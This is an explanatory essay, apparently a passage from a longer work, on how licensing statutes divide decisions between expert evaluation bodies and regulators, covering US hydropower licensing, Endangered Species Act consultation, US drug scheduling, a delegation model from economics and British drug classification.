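# Binding and advisory expert evaluation in licensing decisions

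## How a licensing decision is divided between experts and regulators

In licensing, expert evaluation means that one public body assesses a scientific or technical question for a decision that another body makes. Governments rely on it for medicines, pesticides, banks, dams and addictive drugs. One body judges how toxic a chemical is, or how many fish a dam will kill, and the other decides whether the chemical may go on sale or the dam may run. Statutes differ in who does each job, and even more in how far the experts' judgement limits the officials who decide. Legislators now face the same choice over bodies that run capability evaluations, tests of what an AI model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

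A licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as admitting a paying audience to a concert hall. For example, the owner of an old warehouse might apply to a town for a licence to hold concerts there. The town's licensing office is the regulator, the authority that makes the final legal decision. Before deciding, it asks the fire service to inspect the building. The fire service is the evaluation body, which assesses a technical question for a decision that belongs to someone else. The inspectors report that a crowd of 300 needs six minutes to leave by the two exits. This is a finding, a statement of scientific or technical fact, and others could check it by timing an evacuation. The inspectors also advise the office to license the hall for 150 people. This is a recommendation, a statement of what the regulator should do. It rests on the finding,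 but also on a view about how much danger is tolerable for the sake of holding concerts, which timing an evacuation can't settle.

### Degrees of legal force

The statute determines what the licensing office may do with the fire service's report. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) ranks US consultation statutes from least to most burdensome for the deciding agency. This ranking, with a few devices added from other laws, has seven degrees.

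The weakest arrangement is optional consultation. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers whether to register a pesticide, it "may consult" any other federal agency, but it is free to consult none or to ignore the advice it receives. Freeman and Rossi doubt that such clauses lead to much consultation that would not have happened anyway, though the clauses do stop opponents from arguing later that the consultation was unlawful.

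Under compulsory consultation, the regulator must seek expert advice before it decides on a licence, and a court may overturn a licence that it grants without doing so. The experts' opinion is still advisory, so the regulator may depart from it.

Under a duty to answer, a regulator must follow expert advice or give written reasons for not doing so, a rule that financial supervisors know as "comply or explain". Before the EPA issues regulations under the federal pesticide statute, for instance, it must seek the opinions of the Secretary of Agriculture and the Secretary of Health and Human Services. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response. The EPA can still reject their advice, but its reasoning is then on the record, where a court can examine it and strike down a decision that it finds arbitrary.

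Under deemed adoption, a proposed decision takes effect unless the higher authority objects within a set time. The fire service's limit of 150 would become the legal limit if the licensing office did not object within, say, thirty days. The office keeps its full power to refuse, but must use it before the deadline. The Federal Power Act, the main US statute on hydropower, has a rule of this type for Alaska, which may run its own programme for regulating water power. If the federal regulator issues no final order on the programme in time, the programme is "deemed to be in compliance" under the U.S. Code.

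With a binding finding, the regulator must accept the evaluation body's facts as true but keeps the final decision. If the evaluators found that the hall takes six minutes to empty, the licensing office could not declare that it takes three, but it could still admit 300 people if it were willing to defend six minutes as safe enough. The US drug scheduling statute, which governs how drugs are placed in legal categories that determine how strictly the government controls them, has such a rule for scientific and medical matters. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, the EPA sets standards for radioactive releases from waste repositories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a repository on terms inconsistent with them. This rule is stronger because a standard already contains a judgement about acceptable risk, which the Commission must accept along with the facts.

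If a recommendation is required, the regulator has no power to act without it. For example, a hall cannot open if the fire service never reports. Once the regulator has the recommendation, it can usually still reject the application, and some statutes also let it change the terms.

Finally, the evaluation body may have a veto. The regulator can then refuse a licence that the evaluators would have allowed, but it cannot grant one that they oppose. American statutes often create vetoes by requiring one agency's "concurrence" in another's decision. The Secretary of the Interior needs the EPA's concurrence before issuing regulations on coal-mining waste, and the federal energy regulator needs the Secretary of Defense's concurrence before authorising a liquefied natural gas facility that would affect military training. This is an especially strong form of veto, because an agency can block the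 decision by not replying.

The order is approximate, because a binding finding on the one fact that decides a case may constrain a regulator more than a required recommendation that it is free to refuse. Statutes also combine several degrees of binding force in one decision, as in the American hydropower licence.

### One hydropower licence, several degrees

The five-member Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses dams that the federal government does not own. Other agencies look after the fish, forests and tribal lands that the dams affect. The *Interagency Task Force Report on Agency Recommendations, Conditions, and Prescriptions*, which FERC and those agencies issued jointly in December 2000, sorts the other agencies' contributions by legal force.

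In US hydropower licensing, the strongest conditions that other agencies can place on a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) come from sections 4(e) and 18 of the Federal Power Act. Section 4(e) applies where part of a project is inside a federal reservation, which includes national forests, military land and tribal land. The Secretary whose department supervises the land may set any conditions he or she considers necessary to protect it and keep it usable. Under section 18, the Secretaries of Commerce and the Interior may prescribe fishways, passages that let fish get past a dam. FERC must include both kinds of requirement in any licence it issues, and only a court of appeals can remove them.

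FERC once held that section 4(e) required it to give great weight to the licence conditions proposed by the Secretary of the Interior, but let it decide which ones to include. Since 1895 a water company and its predecessor had diverted the San Luis Rey River in southern California through a canal that crosses three Indian reservations and fed two small power stations. After the company's fifty-year licence ran out, FERC granted a new one in 1979 but rejected or rewrote several conditions on which the Secretary had insisted, including one that would have barred the licensees from interfering with the tribes' use of a specified quantity of water.

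In *Escondido Mutual Water Company v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected that reading. The statute provides that licences "shall" contain the Secretary's conditions, and the Court held that FERC must include them unmodified even when it disagrees. The history supported the Court's conclusion. Before 1920 the Secretaries of War, the Interior and Agriculture each licensed hydropower on their own lands. Congress gave that power to a single commission to end the resulting confusion, but left each Secretary responsible for protecting the land in his care.

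The Secretary, in the Court's summary, "may condition, but may not veto" the licence. FERC can still object to a condition publicly and again in court, and it can refuse the licence if it thinks the project should not go ahead on those terms. The Secretary can set conditions only for reservations that contain some part of the project, so the Court denied this power for three of the six reservations in the dispute. A court of appeals will uphold a condition only if it is reasonably related to protecting the reservation, consistent with the Act and supported by substantial evidence.

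This arrangement falls somewhere between a binding finding and a veto. FERC must adopt the Secretary's recommendation, including its value judgements, but still decides whether to license the dam. In practice a condition can come close to a veto, because an expensive enough fish ladder will make a small dam not worth running. FERC acknowledges in its report that applicants may raise this complaint. The agencies replied that appropriate environmental measures are a cost of doing business, but promised to consider cheaper measures that would meet the same goals.

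Later disputes were about procedure. In 1998 FERC granted a forty-year licence for the Cushman Project, a dam scheme in Washington State. According to FindLaw's summary of *City of Tacoma, Wash. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FERC had overstepped its authority by putting a strict time limit on responsibilities that Congress had given to other agencies. Had the limit stood, FERC could have used its timetable to escape advice that it had no power to reject. In a 2005 amendment, reproduced in Customs Mobile's notes to the statute, Congress told the three departments to set up expedited trial-type hearings in which parties who dispute a condition can cross-examine witnesses. Applicants can therefore challenge the facts behind a condition, but the Secretary still judges what the land needs.

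Recommendations on fish and wildlife have less force. Section 10(j) of the Act covers advice from two federal agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, and from their state counterparts. FERC must base the licence's wildlife conditions on that advice. If it believes that a recommendation may conflict with the Act or another law, it must try to resolve the conflict with the agency, giving "due weight" to the agency's expertise. If that fails, FERC may reject the recommendation only if it publishes findings, with the basis for each, that adopting the recommendation would be inconsistent with the law and that the conditions FERC has chosen instead still protect the wildlife adequately.

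FERC must respond to the recommendations and can reject them only on limited grounds. Freeman and Rossi call this a default position, and they argue that it shifts the burden of evidence onto FERC and turns a once unilateral decision into something like a negotiation. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because the purposes of the Act include power generation as well as fish. FERC can therefore find a recommendation "inconsistent" with them if it would reduce power generation too much for the good it would do. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. FERC* (2000), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that environmental factors deserve equal consideration but have no "preemptive force", and that FERC still determines the public interest. The court upheld FERC's refusal to require a minimum flow of water that would have established a brook trout fishery along 4.5 miles of stream. According to the headnotes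 in Pierce Atwood's copy of the decision, the flow would have cut power production, and FERC also had reason to believe that it would do the region's fish more harm than good by changing the flow in other streams.

All other advice falls under section 10(a). FERC must ask for recommendations from affected Indian tribes and from agencies concerned with matters such as flood control, navigation, irrigation and recreation, and it must consider what they send. It may then accept, modify or reject the recommendations without negotiating or making special findings. The legal force of advice under this statute depends on who gives it, regardless of the quality of the science, so tribes' recommendations about fish also fall under section 10(a), while the same measure proposed by a state wildlife agency would be protected by section 10(j).

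### When liability makes advice bind

Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must also ensure before granting a licence that its action is not likely to jeopardise a listed species, as the D.C. Circuit (2021) explained in a hydropower case. The agency must consult one of the two wildlife services whenever a project might affect such a species, and the service replies with a biological opinion. Formally, the opinion is only advisory, because the agency decides for itself how to proceed.

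In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court considered whether an expert agency could be sued over its advice. The case concerned the Klamath Project, a federal irrigation scheme in Oregon and California. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that running the project as before was likely to jeopardise two species of fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker, and had proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation, which operated the project, announced that it would comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts who stood to lose water then sued the Service but not the Bureau. The government argued that they had sued the wrong agency, since the Service had only advised.

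A unanimous Court disagreed, citing the "virtually determinative effect" of biological opinions and the consequences of ignoring one. The Bureau would have had to justify its disagreement on the record, which ordinarily takes studies of species and habitat outside its expertise. It would also have lost legal protection, because a biological opinion comes with a statement that permits the agency to harm some members of the species only if it keeps to the Service's terms. At the time, anyone who knowingly harmed the animals without that permission faced a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation, or a criminal fine of up to $50,000 and up to a year in prison. The government told the Court that agencies "very rarely" go ahead with conduct that the Service has found likely to jeopardise a species.

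Lawyers still argue about where the pressure to follow the advice comes from. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, attributes it to the threat of penalties, as the Court's text suggests. It was answering Holly Doremus, a law professor, who attributes it to every federal agency's separate duty to avoid jeopardy. If penalties create the pressure, a legislature copying the device can make advice bind without calling it binding, just by protecting those who follow it from liability. If the duty creates the pressure, the legislature also has to write down the outcome that the regulator must avoid.

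In *Bennett*, the Court also allowed the ranchers to challenge the Service's opinion directly because it carried legal consequences, so the Service had to defend its science against people it did not regulate.

### Three positions

Arguments about how to divide these decisions tend towards one of three positions. Some people think the experts' findings should be binding, so that the evaluation body settles the facts and the regulator decides what to do about them. Others would leave the whole decision to an accountable official, usually a minister. They argue that a licence weighs one public good against another, and that voters can remove a minister but not an evaluation body. Those in the middle would let the official decide but require him or her to answer the experts in public.

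Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can separate findings from value judgements. In a dispute over lobster fishing and right whales, the fisheries service had to project the effects of fishing over five decades, and a projection that long depends on how one treats uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit later ruled that Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act does not give listed species the "benefit of the doubt" (Perkins Coie, *DC Court Holds That ESA Section 7 Does Not Give the "Benefit of the Doubt" to Listed Species*). Whether to give that benefit is a value judgement about which error is worse, but it can be part of what looks like a prediction about whales.

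The positions also differ on how strong a regulator's reasons for departing from advice must be, and on whether a constitution permits an unelected body to make the final decision. If regulators nearly always follow advisory bodies, making the advice legally binding may add little. But a high follow rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice, can also arise because officials fear liability, as *Bennett* suggests, or because evaluators recommend only what they expect the regulator to accept. Binding force may also change the evaluators, since people have more reason to sue or lobby a body that decides who gets a licence, or to place allies on it.

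## The case for binding findings: United States drug scheduling

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 made scientific findings binding in American drug law. It regulates drugs that carry a risk of abuse or dependence by placing each in one of five schedules. Schedule I has the strictest controls and Schedule V the loosest. Outside approved research, nobody may make, supply or possess a Schedule I drug. A drug's schedule also affects the penalties for illegal dealing, and a scheduling decision can make it a crime to sell something that shops sold openly the week before.

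The Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, is responsible for the final scheduling decision but has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency in that department. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the scientific evaluation, mostly through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). DEA is therefore the regulator and HHS the evaluation body.

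### From request to rule

Section 811 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. DEA can start a case itself, at HHS's request, or on a petition from any interested party. Before opening formal proceedings to control a drug or remove it from control, DEA must gather data and ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. HHS must also recommend whether to control the drug and, if so, in which schedule. The Act's definition of "control" covers both adding a drug to a schedule and moving it to another. HHS must reply in writing "within a reasonable time", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

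Section 811 lists eight factors for these decisions. DEA must consider all of them, while HHS considers five in full and only the scientific or medical aspects of the other three.

| Factor | Part that HHS considers |
|---|---|
| Actual or relative potential for abuse | Scientific and medical side |
| Scientific evidence of the drug's pharmacological effect | All |
| State of scientific knowledge about the drug | All |
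| History and current pattern of abuse | Scientific and medical side |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Scientific and medical side |
| Risk to public health | All |
| Tendency to cause mental or physical dependence | All |
| Whether the substance is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug | All |

The three shared factors all concern abuse, which depends partly on how the drug acts on people and partly on who is selling it and where. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025), an essay by a health law professor, reports that a lawyer from DEA's predecessor agency drew roughly this line for Congress in 1970. The lawyer called a drug's potential for abuse a scientific matter and its actual abuse a matter for law enforcement.

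HHS's recommendations are "binding on the Attorney General as to such scientific and medical matters", and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General "shall not control" it.

The opening words create a binding finding: if HHS finds that a drug causes severe physical dependence, DEA cannot schedule it on the basis that dependence is mild. The rest of the sentence creates a veto. If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, DEA cannot control it, however much trafficking DEA has uncovered. HHS cannot require DEA to schedule a drug, however. When HHS recommends scheduling, DEA must still decide whether HHS's facts "and all other relevant data" amount to substantial evidence of a potential for abuse that warrants control, and it may conclude that they do not.

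If DEA goes ahead, it must use formal rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing where one of the agency's administrative law judges takes evidence. DEA then makes the findings that the chosen schedule requires. For Schedule I, these are a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and a lack of accepted safety even under medical supervision. Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use and differ mainly in the drug's potential for abuse and dependence. Section 811 does not settle whether "currently accepted medical use" is one of the scientific matters on which HHS binds DEA, a question central to the marijuana dispute.

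In 2015, Congress increased HHS's influence over the scheduling of new medicines. When HHS approves a drug with abuse potential and recommends placing it in Schedules II to V, DEA has 90 days to issue a rule, which takes effect immediately. DEA takes comments and holds any hearing afterwards.

### Five designer benzodiazepines

An ordinary scheduling case can take years, even when nobody disagrees. Clonazolam, diclazepam, etizolam, flualprazolam and flubromazolam are sedatives closely related to prescription tranquillisers such as alprazolam (Xanax). The United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted in 2020 and 2021 to place all five under international control, which obliged the United States to control them too. The Drug Enforcement Administration's final rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), describes the steps that followed.

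DEA asked HHS for an evaluation in two letters of March 2022 and waited more than three years for it. In July 2023, still without it, DEA used an emergency power to place the five drugs in Schedule I for two years. HHS's evaluation, dated 18 June 2025, recommended Schedule I and arrived about five weeks before the emergency order would have lapsed. The Act allows an extension only while permanent proceedings are under way. On 25 July, the day before the deadline, DEA proposed a permanent rule and extended the order for a year.

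Nobody asked for a hearing, and of the 19 comments, six opposed the proposal, five supported it, two asked for a different schedule and six took no side. The opponents' best point was that doctors in some other countries prescribe etizolam. HHS had already acknowledged in its evaluation that other countries had approved etizolam for anxiety and insomnia, but found that the few published clinical studies had important limitations and that no qualified American experts supported its medical use. DEA adopted the conclusion that none of the five drugs had an accepted medical use in the United States, which left Schedule I as the only schedule whose criteria they could meet. The rule appeared on 2 March 2026 and took effect on 1 April, four years after the request.

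HHS and DEA agreed throughout, so the question of how far the advice was binding never arose. DEA still ran its own analysis of all eight factors, including pharmacology, alongside that of HHS. Defenders of binding findings see this as duplication at best, and at worst as a way for the regulator to develop its own science. The delay is a weakness of their model, because an evaluation body can hold up a decision by failing to reply. The public was protected during those three years only because Congress had provided a way around the evaluation.

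### Routes without a binding evaluation

Congress added the emergency power in 1984 because ordinary scheduling could take years. DEA may temporarily place a substance in Schedule I if necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", as long as the substance is in no other schedule and the FDA has not approved it as a medicine. DEA needs to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. It must notify HHS thirty days beforehand and consider any comments HHS makes, so HHS's opinion is only advisory at this stage. The Act bars courts from reviewing the order, which lasts two years and can be extended for a third.

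HHS regains its power when DEA wants to make the control permanent. Marks recounts that in 2002 DEA used an emergency order to put the drug TFMPP in Schedule I, describing it as a hallucinogen with effects like those of MDMA (ecstasy). When the order was about to expire, HHS advised against control, and TFMPP came off the schedules despite DEA's view that it had a high potential for abuse and no medical use.

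A second route depends on treaties. If a treaty in force in October 1970 requires control of a drug, the Attorney General must place it in whichever schedule he considers most appropriate, without an HHS evaluation or the usual findings. The main treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. Lawton (1972) interpreted this exception broadly in *Petition to decontrol marihuana*, a Justice Department legal memorandum. Another government office had objected that most scheduled drugs were also under the Convention, so the ordinary procedure would rarely apply if the exception were broad. Lawton replied that Congress had designed the procedure mainly for newly developed drugs. He also argued that the exception had to cover requests to loosen controls, because an HHS recommendation against control could otherwise force the Attorney General to break a treaty. But the Attorney General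 must first determine what the treaty requires, and if more than one schedule would satisfy it, the ordinary procedure can still decide between them. The government used the treaty route for an order on marijuana in 2026.

Congress gave HHS more to do under the later Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as the five benzodiazepines. HHS determines whether existing American controls are strict enough and, if they are not, can recommend ordinary proceedings. In 1978 Congress also made HHS's recommendations binding on the American representative in negotiations over whether the United Nations commission should list a drug.

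There are two narrower exceptions. DEA can schedule an immediate precursor (a substance readily made into a controlled drug) without consulting HHS. Since 2014, it has also had a separate route for scheduling new anabolic steroids.

Congress can also schedule drugs by statute. It filled the original schedules this way in 1970, added two synthetic stimulants and a group of synthetic marijuana compounds in 2012, and temporarily put a broad class of fentanyl variants in Schedule I in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview for members of Congress, notes that such a law needs no scientific or medical findings. HHS's findings therefore bind DEA in ordinary proceedings but do not bind Congress.

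### What Congress was trying to prevent

The historical argument for binding findings rests on two proposals that Congress rejected. The Nixon administration's first draft gave the Attorney General sole authority over scheduling. The Senate's version required him to seek the health Secretary's advice but let him disregard it.

Doctors and researchers objected strongly. Marks quotes the American Psychiatric Association's "alarm and dismay" that the Justice Department, which was not a health agency, would have sweeping power over medical research and practice. Joseph Cochin, a pharmacologist at Boston University, warned that scientists would find many valuable research drugs almost impossible to obtain. Henry Brill, who chaired the American Medical Association's committee on drug dependence, wanted the health Secretary to make the final decisions on the scientific and medical aspects of scheduling.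 The drug manufacturers' association took a similar view, and its general counsel called the House of Representatives' version of the key section "a satisfactory compromise".

That version became law. Representative Rogers, presenting it to the House, said that the Senate bill had given the Justice Department scientific and medical decisions that were "not in the competency of that Department". Representative Boland explained that the House bill required the Attorney General to follow the Secretary's recommendations, while the Senate bill only required him to ask for them. Representative Carter considered this one of the most important changes in the bill.

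Defenders of binding findings point out that Congress considered a draft that made the health department (HHS) an adviser, then replaced it with a text containing the word "binding". They argue that interpreting the law to make HHS an adviser would give DEA a power that the House took away. They also see a practical reason to divide authority between the two agencies, because drug enforcement officials see the harm that drugs do but rarely see the patients or laboratories that benefit from them, and have no special training in pharmacology.

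The debate is less clear about how far the binding force goes. Rogers described a veto over classifying a substance or moving it "to a higher schedule". Representative Satterfield described a power "to prohibit transfer of a drug from one category to another", which would cover moves in either direction. The enacted sentence expressly provides a veto only over the decision to control a drug at all. Any further binding force has to come from the words "scientific and medical matters".

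### *Gonzales v. Oregon*

The Supreme Court has endorsed this division of labour, although in a case about prescriptions rather than scheduling. Oregon voters legalised physician-assisted suicide in 1994. In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft ruled, apparently without consulting anyone outside his department, that helping a patient to die was not a "legitimate medical purpose" for prescribing a scheduled drug. Under his ruling, Oregon doctors who prescribed lethal doses would be breaking federal law and could lose their registration to prescribe such drugs. The state sued, along with a doctor, a pharmacist and some terminally ill patients.

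In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the Act gave him no such power, partly because it leaves medical judgements to the health Secretary. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion used the example of scheduling, where the Secretary's recommendations on scientific and medical matters bind the Attorney General, who cannot control a substance if the Secretary disagrees. The Act's structure, he wrote, "conveys unwillingness to cede medical judgments to an executive official who lacks medical expertise". He also cited the House committee's statement in its 1970 report that the section was not meant to authorise the Attorney General to carry out medical and scientific research for scheduling.

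The government argued that Ashcroft had made a legal decision rather than a medical one. The Court was unconvinced because his ruling and the legal memorandum behind it relied extensively on medical judgements and the views of the medical profession. This may be the most useful part of the opinion for defenders of binding findings, since a regulator could otherwise avoid any binding finding by describing its own view of the facts as an interpretation of law.

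Still, the case was not about how to schedule a drug, and the Court did not have to decide what happens if evidence at a DEA hearing contradicts HHS. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that Congress had given the Secretary authority in two specific areas, scheduling and addiction treatment, and that this did not imply any broader authority. His reading would confine the Secretary's role but leave the scheduling power in place. The majority's account of scheduling is strong evidence of how the Court understands the Act, but it is not a ruling on the disputed point.

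### Marks and the second veto

Marks makes the most developed modern case for binding findings. He argues that HHS has two vetoes and neglects both. Courts and agencies accept the "control veto", which lets HHS keep a drug out of the schedules altogether. But Marks argues that HHS's binding recommendations also give it a "scheduling veto", which lets it rule out particular schedules.

His example is alprazolam, which is in Schedule IV. Suppose DEA wanted to move it to Schedule II, which requires a high potential for abuse. If HHS had only the control veto, it could stop the move only by recommending that the government stop controlling alprazolam altogether. HHS would probably not want that, so it might approve DEA's plan. But if HHS's finding that alprazolam lacks a high potential for abuse is binding, DEA cannot make one of the findings that Schedule II requires, and alprazolam stays in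 Schedule IV. HHS could therefore block the move without any power over the schedule itself.

The argument is persuasive for criteria as factual as the potential for dependence, but it is weaker as a historical claim. Marks cites an FDA official who wrote in 1980 that DEA might choose a lower schedule than HHS recommended but would not choose a higher one. The official described this as DEA policy, which is different from a legal duty.

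Marks blames the collapse of the division of powers for a "one-way ratcheting effect." By his count, through the end of 2024 the government had added uncontrolled substances to the schedules 487 times and removed substances 19 times. He thinks DEA accepts anecdotes as grounds for controlling a drug but demands rigorous trials before loosening the controls that make such trials slow and expensive. The count alone cannot prove his explanation, since illicit chemists keep producing new drugs and HHS may have agreed with most of the additions. Marks also holds HHS partly responsible because it has sometimes endorsed DEA's analysis without doing its own, as a court found in the MDMA case.

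His best example of HHS using its power is kratom, a Southeast Asian plant that people chew as a stimulant and take in higher doses for pain. In 2016 DEA announced plans to put its two best-known active ingredients in Schedule I, and HHS initially agreed. In 2018, under a new administration, the Assistant Secretary for Health reversed that position, so DEA could not proceed. He wrote that millions of Americans reportedly used kratom, often in place of opioids, and that a ban might push some of them towards heroin or fentanyl, discourage them from talking to their doctors and hamper research.

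Marks regards this as a proper reading of "risk to the public health", a factor that belongs entirely to HHS. But the case also supports criticism of binding findings. The FDA, where the scientists worked, favoured control, and a more senior official overruled it after a change of government. The Act requires DEA to follow the Secretary but does not require the Secretary to follow the scientists. The decisive reasons were also predictions about the effects of a ban, weighed against the dangers of the plant. HHS was entitled to act on them because its recommendation against control binds DEA whether or not it rests on a finding. If everything that affects public health counts as a scientific or medical matter, however, the binding provision covers so much that DEA has very little left to decide.

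DEA's main objection is about fairness to the people it regulates. In 2011 it scheduled carisoprodol, a prescription drug, on HHS's recommendation. At the hearing, a manufacturer that opposed controlling the drug had offered scientific evidence against HHS's findings. The administrative law judge admitted the evidence but concluded that the findings were binding and could not be reopened there. The head of DEA agreed with the manufacturer that this made the hearing "largely superfluous", and she held that the law on formal hearings required DEA to consider contrary evidence, even on science. DEA still accepted HHS's recommendation. It has since maintained that HHS's findings bind it only until it publishes a proposed rule, a position Justice Department lawyers endorsed in 2024 during the marijuana dispute.

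Marks answers that HHS's recommendations exist only to affect the rulemaking, so advice that stops binding when rulemaking begins "effectively bind[s] DEA to nothing". He also argues that a specific statute may narrow the general rules on hearings, which would make evidence against a binding finding irrelevant. This reading of "binding" is hard to fault, but it leaves the manufacturer's complaint unanswered, because a company could lose its market over a scientific error with no hearing at which to correct it. A hearing at HHS before the findings became final, like the ones Congress created for hydropower conditions, would protect companies without returning the scientific decisions to DEA.

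### A formal argument for delegation

Economists have a more general argument for letting the expert decide. It comes from Wouter Dessein's "Authority and Communication in Organizations" (2002), which builds on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). Dessein's paper examines whether an official does better by taking advice from a biased expert or by letting the expert decide.

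Suppose the true state of the world, such as a drug's danger, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the expert can see it. The official wants the strictness of control to equal the danger, and her loss is the square of the difference between them. The expert wants control to be stricter than the official does, by a fixed amount b that both sides know. A lenient expert gives the same results in mirror image.

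If the official delegates, the expert always sets the level too high by b, and the official loses b². If she ignores the expert, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Taking the expert's advice usually works better than ignoring it, but the advice can never be exact. If the official believed precise reports, the expert would add b to each one, the official would learn to subtract it, and the numbers would become meaningless. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can credibly report only that the danger lies within some interval. Each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it to remove the temptation to exaggerate.

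With b = 0.1, each interval must be 0.4 wider than the one before. Three intervals would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, more than the whole range, so the expert can send at most two messages, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for dangers above it. The official responds by setting strictness at the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so misreporting gains the expert nothing. The official's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Her loss under delegation would be 0.1² = 0.01, about a third as much.

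With a bias of b = 0.3, even two intervals are impossible, because one would have to be 1.2 wider than the other. Advice is therefore useless. The official loses 0.083 by deciding alone and 0.09 by delegating, so she should keep the decision. The two losses are equal when the bias is the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29.

The result holds beyond these two examples. When the expert can send N different messages, the official's lowest possible loss from advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. If N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², the loss from delegation. In this model, therefore, delegation is better than advice whenever the advice is informative, because the expert's bias does less harm than the loss of information when the expert has to persuade a sceptical official.

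The model leaves out much that matters for drug scheduling. In the model, the expert is given the whole decision, while section 811 gives HHS authority mainly over facts. If DEA had to accept HHS's facts but could offset them by changing how much risk it tolerated, HHS would again have a reason to shade its findings, as an adviser does. The model also assumes that nobody can check what the expert says. HHS's evaluations are public and cite studies that other scientists can read, so its advice should be more informative than the model allows, which weakens the case for making it binding. The official in the model has no knowledge of her own, whereas DEA knows about seizures and trafficking. The model's expert learns the truth instantly and without effort, but HHS took three years to evaluate the benzodiazepines. The expert's bias is also the same whoever makes the decision, whereas a real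 evaluation body with the final say may face pressure that an adviser would not.

The model leaves out a consideration that favours binding findings, because it counts only the official's losses, as if she wanted what the public wants. Congress did not trust the Justice Department to that extent in 1970. If DEA is biased by d away from what Congress intended, leaving the decision with DEA adds d² to Congress's loss, on top of the loss from whatever information goes missing when HHS can only advise.

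## The case for leaving the decision with an accountable official: British drug classification

A year after Congress made the health department's findings binding on American drug officials, the British Parliament left the whole decision on how to classify a drug with a minister. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 divides illegal drugs into three classes. Class A, which includes heroin and cocaine, carries the heaviest maximum penalties, and Class C the lightest. The Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing, proposes each change of class after hearing from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), a panel of unpaid experts set up by the Act.

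Section 2(5) of the UK Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* requires the Home Secretary to consult the council, or have a recommendation from it, before laying a draft order before Parliament. The Commons and the Lords must each approve the draft, which they cannot amend, and the monarch then makes the order on ministers' advice. When the minister and the council agree, ministers can cite the council's recommendation, as they did in the draft of *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2022*. When they disagree, the minister relies on having consulted it. The section gives the council no veto and does not require the minister to give any explanation.

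Since 2011 the Home Secretary has also had a quicker power to put a new drug under temporary control for up to a year. Section 2B of the Act still requires the minister to consult the council or, in an urgent case, its chair. The British and American systems are much alike only at this emergency stage, where the American health department's opinion is also only advisory.

James Callaghan, the Home Secretary who introduced the bill in 1970, presented the classes as a scientific way of sorting drugs. He said they would reflect accepted dangers and change "in the light of new scientific knowledge" (Society for the Study of Addiction, *Drug classification and harm*). But he had already rejected the expert advice of the Wootton committee, which had wanted lighter penalties for cannabis (Roffey, 2021). The council's predecessor had set up that committee, so those involved knew that ministers might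 refuse the council's advice too.

### Why a minister should decide

The best argument for leaving drug classification to an accountable official is that a drug's class determines how severely people can be punished. Sir David Omand, a former head of the Home Office who reviewed the council for the department (2010), said the primary purpose of the three classes was to set maximum penalties. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that people also take for its trance-like effects, is in Class B, so possessing it carries up to five years in prison and supplying it up to fourteen. In Class A the maximums would be seven years and life. Doctors can explain what ketamine does to the bladder, but their training gives them no special insight into whether a nineteen-year-old who sells it to friends should risk a life sentence. A legislature has good reason to leave that decision to people who answer to voters.

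Ministers also weigh effects that a harm assessment covers badly or leaves out, such as demands on police time, how teenagers interpret a change of class, and the liberty of people who use a drug with few problems. Some of these effects support stricter control and some weigh against it, and there is no common unit for adding them up.

Experts can also share the same mistake. Stevens and Measham, two British criminologists, give an example in *The 'drug policy ratchet'* (2014). John Warnock, who ran Egypt's lunacy department under British rule, concluded that cannabis caused 41 per cent of the country's cases of insanity. He spoke little Arabic and took patients' denials that they used cannabis as a sure sign that they did. His figures informed the Geneva conference of 1925, which brought cannabis under international control. Modern panels are far more careful, but their members still tend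 to share professions and sources of evidence. When the council reviewed ketamine, drug users told it that a move to Class A would not reduce use. The existing law had not deterred these users, and the council had no easy way to hear from people who had never started using drugs.

Even the critics accept most of this. Stevens and Measham, one of whom sat on the council, ask readers not to take their article as a plea for scientists to make policy without the democratic process. The dispute in Britain is mainly about how ministers have used their power.

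### Decisions against the council's advice

According to Stevens and Measham, up to 2013 the government explicitly ignored the council only on cannabis in 1978 and 2008, ecstasy in 2009 and "probably" khat in 2013, since the khat ban was still pending when they wrote. It did so again on nitrous oxide in 2023.

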